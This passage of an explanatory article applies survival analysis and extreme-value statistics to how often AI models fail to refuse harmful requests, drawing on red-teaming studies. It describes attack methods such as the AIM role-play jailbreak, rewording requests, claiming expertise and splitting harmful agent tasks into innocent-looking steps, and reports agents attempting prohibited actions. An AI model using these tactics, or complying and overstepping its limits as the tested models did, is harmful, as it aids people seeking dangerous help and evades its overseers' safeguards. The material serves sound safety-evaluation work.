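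The stress test's precision is also easy to overstate. If failure rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average over 90 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points as an estimate for the 18 risk categories together, no matter how many replies the tester collects. Treating the 9,000 replies as independent would wrongly give a standard error of 0.4 points. Broadwater's confidence intervals for the temperature comparison avoid this mistake by resampling whole prompts. In that comparison, raising the sampling temperature hardly changed the failure rate of three models and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from about 8% to 3%.

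### When some requests fail more easily than others

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests 10,000 times to five models with publicly available weights. For comparison, they collected one "greedy" reply per request, in which the software always picks the most likely next word.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
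|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The share of requests that had produced at least one harmful reply kept rising as the samples accumulated, even though the weights and the requests stayed the same. If the horizontal axis showed dates instead of sample numbers, the same curve would look like a safeguard decaying.

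No single p describes such a curve. When every query is a fresh random draw from a fixed pool of traffic, only the average p matters and the formula above holds. When an attacker retries the *same* request, the spread of p across requests also matters. Suppose 60% of requests survive 100 attempts each. If all requests shared one p, the share surviving 1,000 attempts would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. In reality, the easiest requests to break go first, and those that remain tend to be harder.

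Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, the share of unbroken requests then falls as a power law:

S(N) ≈ S(n) × (n/N)^α

Here n is the number of attempts in the test, N is the number the forecast covers, and α measures how quickly success rises with further attempts. With α at 0.4, the 60% of requests that survived 100 attempts would shrink to 24% after 1,000, forty times the share that the single-p calculation gives. The hazard per attempt keeps falling even though each request's failure probability is constant, so the curve has no fixed half-life.

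Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate at 1,000, and report an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The value of α depends on the attack, model, judge and list of requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, for example, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A provider that compared the two attacks on single attempts would have misjudged which was more successful under repeated sampling.

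### A lower bound on the time to an unsafe answer

Many requests have a p so small that they never fail within a practical number of samples. In survival analysis, such requests are called censored. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of samples up to and including a prompt's first unsafe answer as a survival time, T. It gives each new prompt a lower bound, L, rather than an estimate of T. L is chosen so that T should be at least L for 90% of new prompts. A bound of 300 means that the model will probably give at least 299 safe answers before an unsafe one.

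The guarantee comes from checking the bounds on held-out prompts. The researchers first train a predictor to estimate, from a prompt's text, the number of samples by which a given percentage of such prompts would have failed. The predictor doesn't have to be accurate. They then sample answers to a separate set of prompts and count how many fail before their bounds. If more than 10% do, the researchers lower all the bounds by moving to a smaller percentage in the predictor, until no more than 10% fail early. New prompts from the same source should fail early at about the same rate, because they don't differ systematically from the held-out ones.

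Checking a bound of 800 can take 800 samples, which is too many to draw for every prompt. The researchers therefore decide at random, before sampling, whether to check each prompt, favouring prompts that need fewer samples. If they select a prompt that had a one-in-five chance of selection, it counts five times in the miss rate. The censoring is noninformative by design because the researchers decide in advance when observation ends and know every selection probability, whereas an analyst of real chats can only assume that it is noninformative.

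The guarantee holds even if repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent, which is unusual among these methods. The prompts must still be independent draws from one unchanging source. Guaranteed coverage falls short of the target by a margin that shrinks as the number of held-out prompts grows. By the paper's formula, with a target of 90%, 20,000 held-out prompts and a largest weight of 5 would guarantee only about 81% coverage at 95% confidence.

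Actual coverage was much closer to the target in the main experiment. Davidov and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, generate about 30 million completions from 99,442 sentence openings, and an automatic classifier checked them for toxic language. Their bounds achieved close to 90% coverage at every sampling budget, while the predictor's unadjusted bounds were too cautious. The experiment did not test refusals.

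The 90% is an average over all prompts, so a provider that relaxed its other checks on the prompts with the highest bounds couldn't count on 90% within that group. The bounds might be more useful for tracking change. The provider could freeze them at release and check them on fresh prompts each month. If early failures rose from 10% to 20%, a constant rate would no longer credibly explain the results, though the prompts might have changed rather than the model.

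### Forecasting the worst requests in deployment

For the most serious harms, a provider may care less about the average p than about the few requests among millions that are most likely to produce a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the failure probabilities of these worst requests from the probabilities for each request in a small test. When the failure is one fixed harmful sentence, software can calculate its probability directly from the model without waiting for the sentence to appear, so even a test with no failures gives a probability for every request.

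Suppose a tester ranks 1,000 requests by this number. About 1 request in 1,000 reaches the highest value, and about 1 in 100 reaches the tenth highest. The method converts each request's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity. It then fits a straight line to these points and extends it to rarer requests. The fit relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, which predicts a straight line in the far tail for a broad class of distributions.

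If the line runs through 10⁻⁶ for the 1-in-100 request and 10⁻⁴ for the 1-in-1,000 request, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, while rarity grew tenfold. It shrinks by another third at each further tenfold step, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The forecast for the worst request in 100,000 is therefore a failure probability of about 1.7%. With a forecast for every level of rarity, the provider can also estimate the chance of at least one failure in n requests with unequal probabilities:

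1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances and tested two Claude models and the base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 orders for a method that assumes a log-normal distribution. If the 72% and the factor of 50 come from the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average.

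Those results concern the probability of one fixed sentence. In a smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. None of the forecasts covered more than a thousand times as many requests as the test, whereas a popular product may receive millions of times as many as its developer tested.

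*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses how the method goes wrong. The line may bend beyond the test's range, or deployment may contain a rare kind of request that the test lacks. Suppose one request in 100,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of including it, while a million requests in deployment would include about ten. If the test misses it, the line describes only the ordinary requests and the forecast is far too low. A different forecasting formula wouldn't help if the model's behaviour on ordinary requests reveals little about the trick.

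This happens with real prompts too. Schwarzer and Niekum used a sample of toxic prompts from WildChat to forecast the highest probability, across a larger set, that a model would open its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. The two groups came from a random split of the same collection, so the forecast failed without any change in users' behaviour. A provider that trusted it would see much worse failures than it expected and might well blame decay.

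According to the same analysis, random noise usually pushes these forecasts upwards. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst cases follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

### Cheaper estimates of rare failures

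Forecasting from full replies requires a value of p for each request, and estimating a small p by sampling takes many replies. If p is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 replies has only a 5% chance of containing a failure. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed with importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, then collect replies from that version. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

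Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful replies in 500 samples, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate of p is then 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that such estimates matched brute-force results while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The unsafe version has to produce every kind of harmful reply that the original can. If it rarely produces one kind, most runs will underestimate p. The researchers limit this risk by mixing the original model's word probabilities into the unsafe version's and tuning the mixture on a tenth of the requests. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

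Estimates that needed less compute made it practical to study how wording affects p. The researchers had another AI model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests, and found that rewording a request could change p by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobia had a p of about one in a million, while its most effective rewording had a p of 19%. A long run of clean samples from one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond to another.

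Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst-case risk in the remaining 70%, and the forecasts were close. Because the split was random, nearly every original request would have had rewordings in both groups, which makes this easier than forecasting for unfamiliar requests.

### Independence, representative requests and the scorer

Dependence between samples leaves the expected number of failures at n × p but makes almost every other estimate less certain. Suppose a test samples 100 replies to each of 10 prompts and finds no failures. If each prompt's replies are always either all safe or all unsafe, the test is in effect only 10 trials, and the upper limit on p is 26% rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent replies would give.

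Failures in deployment can also cluster, for instance when someone finds a prompt that works and sends it repeatedly. If failures always came in groups of ten, an average of 10 a day would mean no failures on 37% of days and 20 or more on 26% of days, even with p constant. A jump from 10 to 20 would then be unremarkable. Counting affected accounts or distinct prompts instead of replies removes much of this problem. Replies within one conversation need separate treatment because the hazard can change as the conversation grows (see "Long conversations, measured as time to first failure").

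Each method also assumes that the test requests resemble those in deployment. Jones and colleagues did not test cases where the two differ, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. A change in the mix of requests can raise failures per request even if the model stays the same, so evidence against a constant average p does not by itself show that the model's refusals have weakened.

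The scorer's definition of failure can affect the result as much as the sampling does. Broadwater instructed the judge to mark any reply to a harmful prompt as a failure unless it contained an explicit refusal, even if the reply was safe and ethical in tone. Such replies, together with partial compliance, account for 14 of Gemma's 19.5 percentage points. Broadwater checked 100 labels by hand and recommends a closer audit of this boundary.

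Heavy sampling also magnifies small scoring errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1 safe reply in 10,000, a request that the model always refuses has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. An error rate of 1.35 in 10,000, spread evenly over the requests, would alone reproduce the 74% that Angell and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B. If errors are again spread evenly, the lower figure for Olmo-3-7B implies that the same judge wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of that model's replies, but its error rate may differ between models. The match between importance sampling and brute force can't show whether the flags are errors, because the same judge scored both. A reasonable check would be to read one flagged reply for each request, or about 230 replies for Llama-3.1-8B.

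## Long conversations, measured as time to first failure

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote on its website that ChatGPT's safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and can be less reliable in long ones. The post doesn't give a rate of decline, a model version or the number of turns after which the decline begins. In survival analysis terms, OpenAI is in effect claiming that the hazard per turn rises as a conversation gets longer.

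A rising total of failures is not enough to support that claim, since a constant hazard of 1% per turn would also cause about 40% of conversations to fail by turn 50. A single reliability figure is not enough either, especially if it is unclear whether it applies to conversations or replies. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later reported that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. That is a fairly good result if it means that 95% of whole conversations are free of failures, but if it applies to single replies and failures are independent, 95% reliability would leave only 36% of 20-reply conversations free of them.

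### Fitting a survival curve to conversations

Suppose ten volunteers each hold one conversation of up to eight turns with a model, and in every turn they ask for something it should refuse. Five of them claim to be experts with a professional need. Two stop early for unrelated reasons, one after turn 2 and one after turn 4. The model fails in four conversations.

| Turn with a failure | Conversations still running (expert + other) | Which kind failed | Share that got through the turn | Survival so far |
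|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 (5 + 5) | Expert | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | 8 (4 + 4) | Expert | 7/8 | 79% |
| 4 | 7 (3 + 4) | Other | 6/7 | 68% |
| 6 | 5 (2 + 3) | Expert | 4/5 | 54% |

The last column is the Kaplan–Meier curve, the running product of the share of conversations that got through each turn without a failure. The risk set at a given turn is the set of conversations still running. Conversations that volunteers stopped early count in the risk set until they end, and the four that reach turn 8 without a failure are censored there.

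Greenwood's formula gives the standard error of the survival estimate. It sums d/(n(n − d)) over the turns, where n is the size of the risk set and d is the number of failures at each turn. Here the sum is 0.103. The standard error is the survival estimate times the square root of that sum, or 17 percentage points. A 95% interval, computed on a transformed scale that keeps it between 0 and 100%, runs from 18% to 80%, so ten conversations are clearly too few for a precise estimate.

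In real chats, a turn can hardly produce a failure to refuse unless the user asks for something harmful. If users make harmful requests in only one turn out of ten, the hazard per turn will be about a tenth of the hazard per harmful request. A rise in the hazard per turn late in conversations could then mean only that users tend to make their harmful requests late. Counting harmful requests instead of turns avoids this problem, if someone has labelled them.

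### Comparing kinds of conversation with a Cox model

The volunteers who claimed expertise seem to have broken the model more often. A Cox proportional-hazards model estimates by how much:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here x is 1 if the user claims expertise and 0 otherwise, and h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at turn t. A claim of expertise multiplies the hazard at every turn by the hazard ratio, r = e^β.

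To fit the model, the analyst calculates, for each failure, the probability that this conversation would be the one to fail out of all those still running. At turn 2 there are five experts with weight r and five others with weight 1, so the probability for the expert conversation that failed is r/(5r + 5). The probabilities for the other three failures are r/(4r + 4), 1/(3r + 4) and r/(2r + 3). The estimate of r is the value that maximises the product of all four probabilities, about 3.6. Its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 35, so the data are compatible with experts doing worse than the others or far better.

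The baseline hazard cancels out of these fractions, so the analyst doesn't need to assume anything about how risk changes from turn to turn, but also learns nothing about it. A hazard ratio alone therefore doesn't show how fast conversations fail. If 98% of ordinary conversations survive eight turns, a hazard ratio of 2 lowers that to about 96% for experts; if 80% survive, the same ratio lowers it to about 64%.

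The model also assumes that the ratio is the same at every turn. If a claim of expertise works only at the start, the fitted ratio averages a large early effect with a later effect of zero. In short tests there is a further difficulty, since many conversations fail in the same round and the basic calculation takes failures one at a time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses a regression made for discrete steps instead:

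log(h/(1 − h)) = αₜ + βx

The software fits this model to a table with one row for each run at each step. Every step has its own α, so the fit gives the hazard at each step as well as the effect of x. This makes it the more useful model for measuring how fast safeguards weaken.

### Nine models under eight rounds of pressure

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) is the most detailed application of time-to-failure analysis to conversations. The study gave nine language models 700 academic questions from 39 subjects and kept only the conversations in which the first answer was correct. Up to eight follow-up messages then put pressure on the model, for example by doubting the answer, claiming expertise or suggesting a wrong alternative. Failure was the first answer that departed from the correct one, and conversations without a failure by round eight were censored. The data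 cover 36,951 turns.

This event is an inconsistent answer, not a failed refusal. A model that abandons a correct answer to a physics question hasn't helped anyone do harm, and its developer may have trained it much harder to refuse dangerous requests than to keep its physics answers consistent. The study is useful for its methods and as evidence of how models change their answers under pressure, but its times don't measure how long refusals last.

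Li and colleagues divided conversations into three risk groups. With the basic Cox model, median survival was 4.2 rounds in the high-risk group, 6.2 in the middle group and at least 7.8 in the low-risk group, where the test was too short to establish the median. The hazard in the high-risk group was 2.34 times that in the low-risk group with this model, and the ratio ranged from 1.87 to 2.67 across the six models they tried.

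What made a conversation high-risk is less clear. The researchers used software that converts text into numbers to measure "drift", or how much the user's messages differed in content. Abrupt drift from one message to the next was associated with a much higher hazard (a ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o), while a large total drift over the conversation was associated with a lower one. Yet the paper describes the high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most total drift, which contradicts that result. The researchers may instead have grouped conversations by each model's predicted risk.

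Both findings about drift have other possible explanations. The follow-ups came from eight templates, so the drift between two messages depends largely on which templates they used, and some templates may be more persuasive. Total drift can only grow while a conversation continues. Li and colleagues checked its protective effect with a second kind of model, the accelerated failure time model, in which each factor stretches or shrinks the time to failure. But that model used summaries of each whole conversation. If total drift is counted only up to the first failure, conversations that last longer will have more drift because they lasted longer, and the check would show a protective effect even if there were none.

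The Cox models were good at ranking conversations by risk but poor at predicting survival. Their concordance index, the share of comparable pairs in which the conversation with the higher predicted risk fails first, was 0.86 to 0.87, where random guessing gives 0.5. By round eight, their Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Statistical tests also showed that the effect of abrupt drift changed from round to round, which violates the models' central assumption that effects stay constant over time.

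The accelerated failure time models scored much better, averaging about 0.18, and Li and colleagues prefer them. But some of the advantage looks artificial. One of these models scored 0.000 in round eight, which would mean it predicted every outcome perfectly, even though it did not rank the conversations perfectly. This may be due to how the scoring handles the end of the test.

### Counting approaches instead of turns

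Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, studied an event much closer to a failed refusal. They tested AI agents, models that can use software tools, on 44 harmful tasks, each worded four ways, for a total of 176 prompts. An automated attacker planned an innocent-looking approach, broke the task into steps and asked for them one at a time over at most ten turns. If the agent did not complete every step, the attacker tried a new approach, up to a limit of ten approaches. The event was the agent first completing the whole illicit task within a single approach, and time was measured as the number of approaches tried.

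Prompts that none of the ten approaches broke were censored at ten. Talokar and colleagues plotted one minus the Kaplan–Meier curve, which gives the share of prompts broken so far, and summarised it by adding up that share over the ten approaches. This sum is an average over prompts, in which a prompt broken by the first approach counts as 10, one broken by the tenth counts as 1, and one never broken counts as 0. Two models with the same final share can therefore get different scores if one breaks sooner.

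In English, the attacker eventually succeeded on about 85% of prompts against Qwen3-Next, 68% against DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% against Gemini 3 Flash, 44% against GPT-5.1 and 29% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The confidence intervals for the curves are probably too narrow, because Greenwood's formula treats the prompts as independent even though the four wordings of a task are related.

To compare languages, the researchers fitted a Cox model with a separate baseline hazard for each task, so that they compared attacks on the same task and easy tasks could not distort the results. Of 18 hazard ratios relative to English, 13 had intervals that included 1. For Gemini 3 Flash, attacks in Urdu had 1.18 to 2.08 times the hazard of attacks in English. For Qwen3-Next, attacks in Telugu had 0.44 to 0.74 times the hazard, but Talokar and colleagues attribute this mainly to clumsy use of tools in Telugu. The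 agent often attempted the harmful task but failed, so a low hazard of completing an illicit task can reflect incompetence as well as refusal.

Each approach opens a new conversation, so nothing that happened in one affects the agent in the next. The curve measures how much effort an attacker needs, much as repeated samples of one prompt do (see "Repeated sampling, where a constant failure rate looks like decay"). On a separate score for how much of each harmful task the agent completed, the five models reached between 28% and 68% after five approaches, and five more added only 3 to 5 percentage points for each model. The later gain was small because most of the prompts that were easy to break had already been broken, while the agents themselves had not changed.

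### How the hazard can fall or rise while every conversation stays the same

The pooled hazard per turn can also fall while each conversation's hazard stays constant, as in the earlier example with hazards of 20% and 1%. Suppose half of 1,000 conversations have a constant hazard of 0.30 per turn and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.02. The pooled hazard falls from 0.16 in the first turn to about 0.08 in the fifth, because only 120 of the high-hazard conversations reach the fifth turn without a failure, compared with 461 of the low-hazard ones.

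A high-hazard user who has reached turn five still has a 30% chance of making the model fail on that turn. A provider could miss this if it took the curve to mean that its model becomes more careful as a conversation goes on, and might allow longer conversations for that reason. Replaying conversations would reveal the mixture. If every conversation had a hazard of 0.16 in the first turn, two independent replays of that turn would both fail in 2.6% of conversations, compared with 4.5% in the mixture.

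Pooling conversations that have different constant hazards can make the overall hazard fall over time, but cannot make it rise. A rising hazard in a test that nobody leaves early is therefore better evidence of a real change within conversations than a falling one. Li and colleagues' data may show such a rise. They tested a warning system on 140 conversations, of which 88 failed, on average in round 5.7. With a constant hazard and the same number of failures, the average would have been about round 3.9. The failures seem to have come late, either because pressure built up or because the more persuasive messages tended to arrive in later rounds.

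Outside a test, users can leave, and why they leave can distort the curve in either direction. The table shows what a provider would estimate from the same 1,000 conversations in three situations. In the second, half of the low-hazard users give up after each refusal. In the third, the provider suspends half of the remaining high-hazard users after each turn.

| | Everyone stays | Low-hazard users leave | Provider suspends high-hazard users |
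|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard in turn 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Hazard in turn 2 | 14% | 18% | 9% |
| Hazard in turn 3 | 11% | 21% | 5% |
| Hazard in turn 4 | 9% | 23% | 3% |
| Hazard in turn 5 | 8% | 25% | 2% |
| Kaplan–Meier survival after turn 5 | 54% | 32% | 68% |

In the second situation, the hazard appears to rise by half over five turns because the people who remain are increasingly those who were most likely to succeed from the start. The same rise would appear if long conversations wore down the model's safety training. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that censoring is uninformative, which is false here, so its survival estimate is 32%, far below the 54% that would have survived if everyone had stayed.

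More data would not help. Without assuming anything about the users who left, the provider can conclude from the second situation only that between 11% and 57% of all conversations would have survived. The lower limit assumes that every user who left would have succeeded by turn five, and the upper limit assumes that none would have.

Better records can narrow this range. If the provider can tell the two kinds of user apart from their first messages, it can fit a separate curve to each kind and average the two, which gives the correct 54%. A related method gives extra weight to users who stayed, so if only a third of similar users stayed, each of them counts three times. Both methods fail if people leave for reasons that the records don't capture. The provider itself causes some departures. According to OpenAI's 2025 post, ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, and staff can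 ban users who plan to harm others.

A tester can avoid the problem by fixing the length of every conversation in advance and having volunteers or software play the user to the end. The result applies to those scripted users, who may be more persistent than real ones.

### Longer context, with refusals moving both ways

If long conversations weaken safety training in general, refusal rates should fall as a model's input gets longer. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested this on four AI agents by adding up to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of irrelevant material to harmful tasks. They took the tasks, in their easiest wording, from the same collection as Talokar and colleagues. In the main experiment, they added random tokens after the task.

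The refusal rates moved in opposite directions. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks with no padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens, but its rate was lower again at 800,000. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused much less often as the padding grew. GPT-5's rate was high and did not fall up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate dipped slightly, then jumped as the text approached the model's maximum length. A curve of steady decay would fit only one of the four models, Grok 4 Fast.

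The speed of decline is uncertain even for Grok 4 Fast, because the paper gives two different refusal rates at 200,000 tokens. The abstract gives about 10%, while the main text says half the original 80%. If the decline were exponential, the half-life would be about 67,000 tokens using the first figure and 200,000 using the second.

Agents also did not always complete the harmful tasks they failed to refuse. Grok 4 Fast's performance on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and its completion of harmful tasks also fell sharply. With that much padding, it often neither refused nor did what the user asked. GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmless tasks halved, from 80% to 40%, while its score on harmful tasks fell to a third. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the additional refusals. Companies that pass requests on to the models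 may also have applied their own filters, whose effects the researchers could not separate from the models' behaviour.

Padding isolates the effect of length, but it leaves out the persuasion, emotional history and earlier replies in which the model partly gave in that a real conversation can contain. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement about long interactions. It does show that length alone affects models differently, so a rate measured on one model cannot be assumed for another.

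Hadeliya and colleagues found that some agents refused only after they had begun the task. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with longer context, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that searches for harmful material and then declines to post it counts as having refused, although it has already done part of the work.

### What logs must record

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, worked out which records an analyst needs to estimate a hazard per step, and then checked 102 safety evaluations of AI agents against the list. In Bouke's model, each attempt by an agent can end the run in one of three main ways: the agent completes the task within its limits, stops safely, or oversteps its limits. Otherwise the run continues. These endings compete, since a run that stops safely can no longer overstep.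 The probability of overstepping within K attempts is

F(K) = Σ e(t) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1)), summed over t = 1 to K

where e(t) is the hazard of overstepping at attempt t and h(t) is the hazard of ending in any way. If overstepping and completion each have a hazard of 1% per attempt, and no run ends otherwise, about 9% of runs overstep within ten attempts. If each has a hazard of 10%, about 45% do, though the two endings are equally likely in both cases.

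The formula estimates a different quantity from the Kaplan–Meier curve. In the example where low-hazard users leave, 435 of the 1,000 conversations fail within five turns, so F(5) is about 44%. The Kaplan–Meier curve gives 68%, because it is meant to estimate the share that would have failed if nobody had left. A provider can calculate the 44% directly from complete logs without assuming anything about the users who left, but the figure applies to later conversations only if users keep leaving in the same way.

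None of the 102 evaluations reported everything the full model needs. Only 26 released step-by-step records, and six of those released only some of them. In 79, the published results did not separate runs that used up their attempts from runs that failed, so an analyst can't tell which runs were censored. The evaluations also used 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time, and hazards in different units can't be compared.

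Only 23 evaluations distinguished, at least partly, between attempts that the surrounding system blocked and attempts that took effect. Without that distinction, the hazard of overstepping is again a product of two unknowns, the chance that the agent tries and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Bouke cites a study in which one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. If an evaluation recorded only the 41%, a later fall in that figure could mean that the agent behaved better or that its operator had tightened the permissions. A chat provider faces the same ambiguity if a separate filter blocks some harmful replies.

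An evaluation must fix the limit on attempts in advance, because stopping a run based on how it is going is informative censoring. It should also state whether the agent knows the limit, which 90 of the 102 evaluations left unclear. An agent that knows it has two attempts left may behave differently from one that knows it has fifty, so a hazard measured under one limit may not hold under another.

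The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because one person did the first extraction, and a second reader agreed with it on 73% to 77% of a sample when judging whether evaluations separated blocked attempts, separated exhausted budgets or released records. Resolving every doubtful case the other way would raise the count from 79 to 90. Even under the most generous reading, no evaluation would meet all the conditions.

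A comparable log for refusals in chat would have one row per turn, recording whether the user asked for something harmful, whether the model refused, complied or did neither, whether a filter stepped in, and, on the last turn, why the conversation ended. OpenAI has pointed out that some risks become visible only as a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations, so the log also needs a rule for deciding at which turn such a failure began. Each row should also include the model version, because the model behind a product name can change, as it did for ChatGPT-5 between two test dates (see "Testing the same commercial model months apart").

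## Testing the same commercial model months apart

Researchers, regulators and business customers outside the company that runs a model rarely see logs like these. They can instead send the model a fixed list of test requests, called a probe set, and repeat it some months later. As with replayed conversations, using the same requests prevents changes in what the public asks from affecting the result, but chance or a change in the tester's methods can still affect it.

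### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In the best-known example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. One task consisted of 100 sensitive questions that the models should not answer directly. The researchers labelled every reply by hand. They then repeated the questions inside AIM ("always intelligent and Machiavellian"), a popular jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story.

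| Share of questions answered directly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain questions | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain questions | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became more likely to refuse both plain questions and the jailbreak. GPT-3.5 became less likely to refuse plain questions and slightly more likely to refuse the jailbreak. Whether ChatGPT's refusals appeared to be weakening or strengthening therefore depended on which model and which type of prompt were tested.

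Chance could explain the changes in GPT-3.5. On the jailbreak test, four answers switched, all towards refusal. If switches in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight. For the plain questions, the only available measure of how much an unchanged model's replies vary comes from a different task, a survey of 1,506 multiple-choice opinion questions that Chen and colleagues ran twice on each version. Two runs of GPT-3.5's March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of its June version on 7.0%, while the two versions disagreed with each other on 27%. If refusals varied as much as the June version's opinions, about 7 replies in 100 would switch between two runs, some in each direction, and the number of direct answers would change by six or more about one time in 25. The rise from 2 direct answers to 8 is therefore only moderate evidence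 of a real change, while GPT-4's fall from 21 to 5 is far too large for chance.

Another of the study's tasks, writing code, shows how scoring can mislead. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With these marks removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. The wording of refusals also changed. GPT-4 often explained its refusals at length in March but tended to give a one-line apology in June. A program that detected refusals by their wording could have wrongly recorded this as a change in how often the model refused.

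Chen and colleagues found the drop from 52% to 10% by comparing two versions that OpenAI had labelled with different dates, but *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites it as having happened without a version change. Unannounced changes do happen, though. The paper also cites Anthropic's account of three faults in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. The paper's own evidence is weaker. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every check one day and failed one the next. This may have been chance, because Chishti and colleagues ran each prompt only three to five times, and outputs from identical prompts sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

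### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

A commercial model can behave very differently two months later under the same name. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues found this when they tested ChatGPT-5 for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

The tests measured how chatbots respond to delusional and conspiratorial thinking, which is a different safeguard from refusal. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a suggestible user for 20 turns, beginning with each of 14 opening messages. Graders looked for four harmful behaviours, such as treating a delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They rated each instance's strength from 1 to 3.

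The researchers tested ChatGPT-5 through its API in early October 2025. They compared the results with mid-August data from Spiral-Bench, a public test whose 30 openings include the 14 they used. In August, the model scored about ten times as high for harmful behaviour as for protective behaviour. By October, its protective score was well above its harmful score. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates.

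The change was an improvement, and OpenAI has described a likely cause. The researchers tested gpt-5-chat-latest, a name that points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, which reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also compared its 15 August and 3 October versions on prompts about other harms. The share of acceptable replies rose from 78.5% to 91.0% for exploitative sexual content but fell from 93.3% to 92.5% for extremism.

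Different teams collected the August and October data, so differences in set-up could still explain part of the reversal. The steady result for ChatGPT-4o is evidence against this, because a stricter grader or a less suggestible simulated user should have changed its scores too. But ChatGPT-4o is an imperfect control, because the name chatgpt-4o-latest also points to a version that OpenAI can replace, and because the model showed so little protective behaviour that a small change in grading would have been hard to see.

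The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations for this comparison. When people graded the October conversations, protective behaviour averaged 5.05 per turn and harmful behaviour 1.95, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. The simulated user also reacts to the model, so a small difference in an early reply can grow over 20 turns.

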